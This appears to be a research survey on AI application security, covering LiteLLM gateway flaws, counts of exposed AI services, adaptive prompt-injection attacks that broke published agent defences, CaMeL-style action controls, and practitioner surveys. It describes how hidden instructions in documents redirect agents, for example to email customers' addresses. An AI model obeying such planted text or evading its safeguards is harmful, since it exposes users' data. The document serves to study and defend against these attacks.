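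The behaviour becomes dangerous in LiteLLM's gateway, which lets users test the connection to an MCP server before adding it. For a stdio server, users supply the command to run. Someone doing this on a laptop already controls the machine, but on a gateway shared by a whole company, the feature let anyone with a valid key run commands on the machine that holds everybody's passwords for model providers. LiteLLM's maintainers fixed this in version 1.83.7 by requiring an administrator's role. Users checking their version may also want to look up CVE-2026-42271, another entry for LiteLLM's MCP endpoints.

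It is debatable whether the kit has a flaw. This part of it is meant to start programs, and Python's standard library will also run any command that a developer passes to it. A list of permitted commands in the kit would break some legitimate servers and might give little protection, since the programs that commonly start MCP servers, such as Python, can run almost any code. On this view, LiteLLM's developers made the mistake by passing a user's text to a function that was never meant to receive it.

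On the other hand, many projects use the same kit, and each can make the same mistake. A change in the kit would reach them all as they upgraded, whereas a warning in the documentation helps only developers who read it. Ray's documentation had also told users to keep strangers out, and many did not. LiteLLM's developers seem mostly responsible for their own gateway, but Anthropic could still make the mistake less likely, for example by requiring developers to confirm that a command doesn't come from a remote user. In October, LiteLLM's maintainers went further than their first fix and turned stdio servers off by default.

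The maintainers stressed that exploiting the flaw required a valid key. That requirement kept strangers out only as long as the key system worked, and the key system had problems of its own that spring. Until version 1.83.7, the code that checks keys had the SQL injection flaw.

Writing credentials to logs is another very old mistake. In March, LiteLLM reported that some custom guardrails (filters that check requests and answers) had caused the gateway to log callers' credentials in plain text. This required no attack, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system might have been able to read the credentials.

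### Counting exposed services

In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning internet addresses where an AI service can be reached. Only 2 percent had an HTTP authentication gate, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). The company sells private internet connections, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a large number.

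A gate of this kind makes a web server require credentials before it returns anything. Many properly protected services instead return an ordinary page with a login form, or show everyone a harmless status message but require a key for any real work. The number of services that would carry out a stranger's requests may therefore be well below 36,000.

The internet-scanning company Censys independently counted 315 affected Ray machines worldwide on 28 March 2024, according to its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). That is far fewer than the thousands of exposed servers reported the same month by Oligo, whose researchers named the attacks. Censys also found a login page on 77 percent of the machines it counted, even though Ray had no login at the time. Some of those pages may have belonged to a proxy that protected Ray, and others to an unrelated program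 on the same machine.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000 by November 2025, although they also gave a figure of over 200,000 in the same article. They acknowledged that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Decoys can make up most of such a count, so the raw figure is weak evidence of how many real servers were exposed. In February 2024, the search engine Shodan listed more than 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program for shared documents, but only about 4,000 were genuine, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for Ray, but if it held, about 3,800 of the 230,000 servers would be real.

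Counts made in good faith can also differ because they measure different things. For OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, SecurityScorecard's estimate was 135,000 in February 2026, and Censys's was 63,070 on 31 March. A post on longform.social comparing the two describes both methods as sound. It also notes that an owner who closes OpenClaw's usual port disappears from the count, while other programs on the same machine may remain exposed. Censys found database services on thousands of the OpenClaw machines, but an outside scan can't show whether a database contains customer records or is empty.

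Scanners may also fail to recognise newer programs. Yang and colleagues explain that the main databases of software signatures lack entries for many AI services. Some projects number their versions in ways that ordinary tools can't compare. For example, one build of llama.cpp, a program for running models, is numbered b7824. A scanner might then find a service but not determine whether it has the latest fix.

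An exposed endpoint is therefore good evidence only that something answered at that address on the day of the scan. To show that a stranger could misuse it, a researcher would have to confirm that it was genuine and accepted requests without credentials, and testing this on someone else's machine may be illegal. The job histories that Oligo found on compromised clusters are better evidence of harm than the scan totals, though they come from fewer machines. The totals also leave out services that aren't visible from the internet, including the laptops at risk from Ray's browser flaw.

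## Do published defences survive new attacks?

Anyscale could keep strangers from sending jobs to Ray by requiring a token. Prompt injection has no known equivalent fix, so the heat pump firm's engineer has to choose among partial defences, such as filters, protective instructions and specially trained models. The developers of these defences often report that almost no attacks got through. When other researchers re-tested such defences with attacks designed to defeat them, most of the defences failed.

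### What a 95 percent score means

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If a filter's developers test it on 100 known prompt injections and it stops 95, the attack success rate is 5 percent. This is a static test, because the injections existed before the filter and nobody rewrites the ones that fail.

A real attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

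1 − 0.95ⁿ

or 40 percent for ten attempts and 92 percent for fifty. An attacker who learns from failures does better. Suppose each refusal raises the next attempt's chance by five percentage points, so that the second has a 10 percent chance, the third 15 percent, and so on. After ten attempts, the attacker has a 97 percent chance of having succeeded at least once. The rate of learning is invented, but the static test would give the filter the same score however fast attackers learn.

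Real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after a hundred. Retrying helped less than that, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt figure would still have badly underestimated the risk.

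An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker has this knowledge, because designs leak and many are public. If the engineer's filter is free to download, an attacker can practise against a copy and send the firm only the message that works.

### Two rounds of broken image defences

Researchers had already faced this question with adversarial examples. An attacker uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, to alter an image in many small steps.

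Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient hard for attackers to use. Some processed the picture in a way that had no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others used so many calculation steps that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Attacks that followed the gradient then failed, although altered pictures that would fool the model still existed.

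These defences were often simple to get around. Many of them first clean the picture with a function *g*, then pass it to the classifier *f*. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so *g(x)* ≈ *x*. Athalye and colleagues ran the real cleaning step but calculated the gradient as if *g* had changed nothing. This gradient was slightly wrong at each step but good enough for the attack to work over many steps. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. In four cases, the defence on its own left the model with zero percent accuracy on the altered pictures.

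Adversarial training did better. It creates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A model trained this way kept 47 percent accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute its developers' claims. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method works poorly for larger models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The paper also notes that defences with proofs need a lot of computing and typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

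By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got round all thirteen of the recent defences they tested from leading conferences. The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks built from well-known methods, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

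They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences. They also accept that some of the techniques might help in another form. But all the developers who replied agreed that the attacks worked, so the tests were probably fair.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its maker's rules. The defences fall into four families:

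- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, so that the model can tell it apart and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. RPO adds a piece of text that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
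- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the document.

Each attack repeatedly proposed messages, scored the results and used the best messages to propose better ones. In the first, a program used gradients to find better messages. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for progress. In the third, a language model rewrote promising earlier messages. In the fourth, more than 500 people wrote messages by hand in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

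The most complete results come from 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. The search attack had up to 800 tries at each scenario. In the table, all figures are percentages; the first three columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
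|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The static attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any defence added to that model, including one that did nothing, would therefore have scored perfectly on the static test. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of the same scenarios.

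PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Protect AI reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. With GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time against Protect AI and 75 percent with no defence, but this doesn't show that Protect AI made the model weaker, because its figures leave out some scenarios. The prompting defences had almost no effect on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that they add no protection either, which slightly overstates the result, since Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. They expect that a larger attack budget would close this gap, but did not test it.

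The defences tested in other ways did no better. The attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the user's with more than 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

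Knowing MELON's design helped the attacker. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about MELON and in 95 percent when it had a description of it.

People were still the best attackers. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search tried, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. The best single contestant who tried all 29 had a 75 percent success rate.

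### How far the results apply to a working service

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a fraudster may not have. The search attack had access to the filters' confidence scores as well as their decisions, and it could fail hundreds of times without anyone blocking it. This is a fair way to test whether a defence is secure, but it doesn't measure how often a particular firm would be defrauded.

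The contest data also include success rates for single attempts. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1 percent of submitted messages worked without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. Some messages still worked, so MELON was not a guarantee, but a reduction of that size could be valuable if the heat pump firm suspended accounts after five suspicious messages. This is only one scenario. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3 percent without PromptGuard and 23.8 percent with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The rate may have been higher because more skilled or more practised contestants tried the defended version.

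Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks, but they found that stacking them did not solve the problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detection signals that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them with one message. This is compatible with the stacking result, since three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were similar small classifiers trained on known attacks. But someone would have to test the combination against attacks adapted to it to show that its signals fail independently.

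Carlini is a co-author of the 2018, 2020 and 2025 re-tests, so independent results matter. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. Several more independent studies followed in 2026, with less uniform results.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine ways of stopping a model from revealing secrets, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is a good result on a narrow task. A program can search an answer for a password it already knows, but it has no list of every harmful email an agent might send.

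In June, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported a smaller gap between static and adaptive tests than Nasr and colleagues did. The researchers took the most successful attack of each type against each defence and averaged the results. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from 21.7 percent in static tests to 41.8 percent in adaptive ones, and on Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The gap was smaller even though the researchers were proposing their own defence and so had a reason to make older ones look weak. Their attackers may have been less persistent.

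The newest models are harder to attack. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported tests in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked several models, including itself. Argon was also the most robust target, resisting 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the maximum budget. In a separate test on AgentDojo, the researchers used another model to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had Google's own protections, and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had beaten the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in all their scenarios, half of them within 13 queries.

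The attackers and scenarios differ, so these figures don't give a rate of improvement. They do suggest real progress in making attacks harder. But a third of the attacks on the best model still worked when the attacker kept trying, so the figures don't justify the engineer letting a model read strangers' documents and also trusting it with everything it can reach.

### Harder problems, fewer defence papers

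Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks against language models is making no meaningful progress because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They compare these problems with older work on images, where researchers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and an attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Even this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

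An attacker can send a language model any text, so there is no natural limit on attacks within which to compare two defences. The attacker's goal may be to make the model produce something harmful, and "harmful" has no exact definition. Text is also made of separate units that can't change by a tiny amount, so using gradients to search for attacks works badly, and researchers have no reliable way to find the worst possible input. When a defence survives testing, developers therefore can't tell whether the defence was strong or the search for attacks was weak.

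Measuring whether an attack succeeded is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, it removes those the judge would mark as harmful, so it may score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that both models miss. A defence can also score well by refusing every request. Companies change their hosted models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

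The argument about definitions is strongest for jailbreaks. An agent's actions are often easier to check, because a program can test whether the heat pump service sent a customer's address to a stranger. AgentDojo uses such checks, and the model's tone or choice of words doesn't affect them. But with agents too, attackers can write anything and there is no reliable search. The claim of no progress also looks too sweeping after the 2026 results, although most of that improvement is in the models and is little evidence of whether published defences work.

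Even for agents, researchers use "attack success" for different events. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating three of them. In the heat pump service, a hidden instruction might make the model write that it will email the addresses, make the agent request the email tool, or make the tool send the email. A 40 percent success rate means something different in each case, and a permission check on the tool would prevent only the sending.

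Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and closely examined 22 that had attacked agents and published code, data or other materials. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence, and Baek and colleagues warn that this count doesn't show whether the attacks were adaptive. Ten of the eleven benchmarks they examined cover single agents, so those ten are of little help to a firm whose agents pass messages to one another. The sample of 22 excludes studies without public materials, and Baek and colleagues don't claim it represents the whole field.

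Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They classed 47 as attack papers and 12, all on detection, as defence papers, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Elsewhere they also count five papers on reducing harm as defence papers, which would lower the ratio to 2.8 to 1. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in their sample under either definition.

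They attribute the ratio partly to incentives, since a new attack is easier to publish than a modest improvement to a defence. Attacks are also easier to produce, because a researcher needs only paid access to a model, while testing a defence takes a working agent with tools and an agreed way to measure the result. The ratio doesn't measure wasted effort, though, because one attack paper can test many defences. Nasr and colleagues tested a dozen, and the field would know less if they had published a thirteenth defence instead.

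Researchers' choice of topics may be a bigger problem. Hossain and colleagues found that about 66 percent of the papers concern the model's inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and 4.7 percent concern its actions, such as misusing a tool or escaping an isolated environment. They also found that few researchers test against attackers who adapt.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

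Some researchers no longer rely on the model to recognise an attack. They put ordinary software between the model and its tools to allow or block each action under fixed rules. The idea comes from operating systems of the 1970s. Programmers fixed SQL injection in a similar way, without getting better at spotting hostile text.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose a customer writes, "My order number is in the attached letter. Please email me the delivery date." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

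1. A planning model receives the customer's request and the list of tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the order number in the letter, look up the order, email the date to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. To find the order number, the interpreter gives the letter to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
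4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's rules. One rule might be that delivery details may go only to the email address on the order.
6. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter refuses it or asks a person.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the last ten customers' addresses, the second model may try to follow it. But that model can't send email, and the planning model has already written the program without access to the letter, so the hidden text can't add a step. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change which actions the plan contains and that data can't go anywhere the rules forbid. This holds however the attacker words the message, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the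 rules are right.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the values are correct. The second model could return another customer's order number, and the program would then look up the wrong order. The firm needs a rule that the order must belong to the person asking. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trustworthy, whereas the firm's threat model includes a fraudster typing into the chat box. CaMeL would protect honest customers from hostile documents, but the firm depends on its rules about what each account may do to stop a dishonest customer. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can also be tricked into pasting hostile text into the request, so that the text is wrongly labelled as trustworthy from the start.

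CaMeL's own developers showed that information can still leak through side channels. For example, if a plan fetches a web page only when a customer owes money, the page's owner can tell whether the customer is in debt by whether the request arrives. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python makes such leaks hard to rule out, partly because an error can change which line runs next, and suggests using a simpler language designed for security.

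CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that an agent completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. With CaMeL, the agent also processed about 2.8 times as much text. The drop in completed tasks would be larger for work where the next step depends on what a document says. If the engineer asks an agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planner can't write the program without reading the email. She could approve each exception herself, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

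Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because these fix the agent's plan before it reads the hostile text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. This is a sound reason and counts in CaMeL's favour, but it means CaMeL has not faced the test that broke the twelve other defences. Five of the researchers who ran that test had also helped to design CaMeL. They suggest that a fair test would use tasks in which the agent's plan depends partly on the data.

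Narisetty and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind on Progent, a related defence that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent is easier to adopt than CaMeL because it can sit in front of an existing agent, while CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent. Progent's developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1 percent. In the new trial, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time.

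An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, so the lower figure suggests that this attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one template by hand and did not try the automated searches that had beaten other defences. They describe the result as a single data point. Progent also has a language model write some of its permissions, which gives an attacker another model to attack.

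The heat pump firm could use the same principle without installing either system, by limiting the email tool to the address on the customer's order. A misled model then couldn't email anyone else, though it could still give the customer the wrong delivery date.

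## Why does academic security work seldom enter engineering practice?

The heat pump firm's engineer could limit her email tool without reading any research. To adopt a design such as CaMeL, she would have to hear about it, believe that someone might attempt the kind of attack it prevents on her service, and persuade her employer to pay for rewriting the agent. Surveys and interviews suggest that many practitioners stop at one of the first two steps.

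### Practitioners from 2020 to 2023

The earliest of these studies came from Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

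Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning received ten answers, model stealing (copying a model by collecting its answers) six, and adversarial examples two. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies. Organisations may still have considered these attacks dangerous, since each could name only one, but they seem to have ranked them too low, given the two later attacks on LiteLLM.

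*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021) found low awareness of security among practitioners. Later papers give different figures for its sample size. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives 72 participants, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives 83.

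Boenisch and colleagues measured awareness with a score that combined attacks on models with privacy and ordinary security. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found that practitioners also mix these subjects. They interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might get in. They date the interviews to 2019 but also report holding them online because of the pandemic, so 2020 seems more likely.

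Of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study, seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models, and four thought the problem was somebody else's responsibility. Thirteen mentioned some defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one such as passwords or encryption. Eight also had something in place that makes a model harder to attack, such as a person who checks its results, but often for reasons unrelated to security. One participant, asked about backdoors in models, thought of malicious Python packages. Bieringer and colleagues count this as confusion, though such packages are a sensible thing to worry about.

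Grosse and colleagues then surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17.3 percent) had seen somebody get round an AI system at work, but only five of the 24 described an attack on a model. Six described data breaches, four other ordinary attacks such as cryptocurrency mining, and nine gave no usable details. In two of the five model attacks, self-driving vehicles made errors that the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In another, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would take their jobs.

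Earlier writers had mostly attributed the lack of defences in industry projects to missing knowledge. In 2023, Mink, Kaur and colleagues investigated the reasons in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. According to Kakkad and colleagues, they interviewed 21 people and found that a key obstacle was a lack of exposure to attacks on machine learning systems and to the related tools.

Researchers gathered most of this evidence before companies began connecting language models to email and databases. More than half of the participants in the 2022 questionnaire used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Their answers help explain how firms reacted to a decade of research on such models, but the percentages probably don't describe firms that run agents today.

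### A small study from 2026

In February 2026, Kakkad and colleagues published two studies of how people learn about attacks on models. The first was an online survey of 12 professionals, recruited at a March 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for university alumni. It had five hypotheses:

1. A background in security, machine learning or privacy influences how much people worry about attacks on models.
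2. Professionals learn about these attacks from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players solve a security puzzle to reveal a hidden piece of text.
3. Companies' security policies deal properly with these attacks.
4. Non-technical factors such as time, ethics and money matter when companies adopt defences.
5. Technical factors such as accuracy, time and performance matter too.

Kakkad and colleagues report support for the first, fourth and fifth hypotheses. Seven of the 12 respondents kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, and none mentioned capture-the-flag competitions. Five had met a security problem in a machine learning project. About two thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. The questionnaire had no question about the quality of employers' policies, so the result for the third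 hypothesis is only an inference from the problems respondents described.

The first hypothesis loses its support when the p-values are calculated correctly. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table of answers at least as improbable as the observed one. They calculated the probability of the observed table but did not add those of the other tables that are at least as improbable. For security education they report 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the full sum is 57/792, or 0.072. For work experience in security, the correct value is 0.80, not 0.017. For privacy education, where the published value also contains an arithmetic error, it is 0.73, not 0.001.

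Unexpectedly, only one of the seven people with security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without it. People may also consider security relevant without worrying about it.

In the second study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two CTF challenges of 15 minutes each. Ten specialised in information security and two in AI. In the first, they had to feed sentences to a small model, which retrained on each one, until it was at least 80 percent confident about six product categories. Twelve students succeeded. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's ordering chatbot so that it mistook one kind of cookie for another product, and nobody succeeded. Afterwards, the students were more positive about using CTFs to learn about machine learning and slightly less positive about using them to learn security.

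Kakkad and colleagues tested whether a student's liking for CTFs depends on their field of study and whether it depends on having used CTFs before. They report a link with field of study (p = 0.006), but the full test gives p = 0.074. They found no link with earlier use, but only one of the 15 students had never used a CTF, and given the overall split of opinions, that student's answer could not have made the result significant.

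The two samples can show that some professionals meet these problems and that beginners can manage a short exercise about training data. They can't give rates for the industry, as Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the 12 professionals had been a random sample, about a fifth of all professionals could use CTFs for this purpose without any of them appearing among the 12. The student study had no comparison group and didn't test whether anybody later built a safer system.

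### Knowledge, incentives and tools

The lack of defences is usually explained by a lack of knowledge, and every study from 2020 to 2023 gives this explanation some support. In the 2022 questionnaire, people who said they knew more about attacks on models also worried more about particular attacks, though this may be because worried people read more. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their data and models, and found that the answers did not vary with knowledge of AI security. Teaching engineers about attacks may therefore change what they worry about without changing who can reach their employers' data and models.

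Employers have reasons not to pay for security work. When Bieringer and colleagues asked start-up employees what was on their company's checklist for models, 13 of the 14 who answered named performance and six named security. All 28 organisations in the Microsoft study said AI security was important to their business, but only six would assign anyone to it. A manager notices at once when a defence lowers a model's accuracy, as adversarial training does, but may never learn that the defence prevented an attack. This explanation fits the 2022 questionnaire, in which companies had more protective measures if they had experienced an incident or thought one likely.

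Engineers also lack tools for securing models. In ordinary software, a release pipeline can run security checks each time a programmer changes the code, and other programs can search the code for dangerous patterns without running it. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found few such tools for models. They also described machine learning systems as "illegible" to security analysts, because the systems did not send useful records to the analysts' monitoring software. Evtimov and colleagues add that even checking for invalid inputs and installing patches are hard to apply to models.

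Many analysts assumed that somebody else had already dealt with the problem. They expected libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow to resist these attacks because large companies had released them. Ten of the 28 organisations rented models from outside providers, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust ones.

All three explanations could apply to the heat pump firm at once. Lack of knowledge has the most evidence, but that may be partly because researchers can measure it with a questionnaire. An engineer who knew the research would still need time at work to apply it and tools she could install.

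### What attackers actually do

Practitioners may also have a good reason to ignore the research. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers use simple tactics, and that firms have therefore been sensible to put other defences first. The paper's six authors include researchers at Meta and at the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence. The idea came out of a seminar in July 2022, where Grosse presented survey results and several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess.

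Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning (models with many layers of calculation) to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found decades-old tricks.

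In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method, but academic papers usually count an attack's queries and leave out people's time. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, covering expenses only.

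The survey of 271 practitioners supports part of this argument. Grosse and colleagues compared the access required by six much-studied attacks, including poisoning, adversarial examples and model stealing, with the access firms give outsiders. Each attack was possible against at least one firm. But researchers tended to assume that attackers could alter a larger share of the training data, or send more queries, than most firms allow. For example, if outsiders can access only 1 percent of a company's data, most published poisoning attacks won't work. Grosse and colleagues still think firms need protection, because some attacks need very little access.

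Researchers on network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in a network's traffic, have made similar arguments. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are even less practical if the detector keeps changing. Rapid change may help the defender here, since an attacker who has practised against last month's model faces a different one. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still found gradient attacks impractical in this field and most defences against them too burdensome for their benefit. Its claim that no real attacker has used gradients against such a detector comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so the paper adds no new evidence on that point.

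The argument is also weaker for a chat service than for a hidden detector, because anyone can send the heat pump firm's model a message, and prompt injection needs no gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues would expect a real attacker to try simple tricks first, such as hiding a sentence in a document.

They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That is a reason to install a simple filter, even though most published defences have failed against attacks adapted to them.

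### Single models and whole workflows

Most academic work on adversarial examples uses one standard test. A researcher alters the inputs in a test set and measures what share of them a single model still classifies correctly. Evtimov and colleagues considered it unclear how this test applies to deployed systems.

Practitioners tend to think about more than a single model. Eleven of the 15 whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described their project as a sequence of steps. Six had several models or several separate sequences, and five also described the surrounding product.

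Facebook's spam detection, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision depends on several layers and doesn't come immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped. An attack that always fools the deep learning model in a laboratory might therefore never reach that model on Facebook.

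A workflow can also be weaker than its models because of mistakes in the code that joins them. Testing a single model would miss both the protection and the weak points that the workflow adds.

Companies are partly to blame for this gap. Apruzzese and colleagues say that outsiders can rarely find a complete system to test, and that building a realistic copy is difficult. Bieringer and colleagues wanted to interview staff at two large multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish diagrams of their systems, offer bug bounties and make it easier for researchers to work with them. They also want researchers to release their code, which accompanied only half of the papers they reviewed.

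### Why reported attacks may be few

Few reports of attacks on models could mean that few attacks happen, or that nobody notices them. The Microsoft study found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to such attacks. When an altered input fools a model, the wrong answer looks ordinary, and a firm that doesn't keep its inputs has nothing to investigate.

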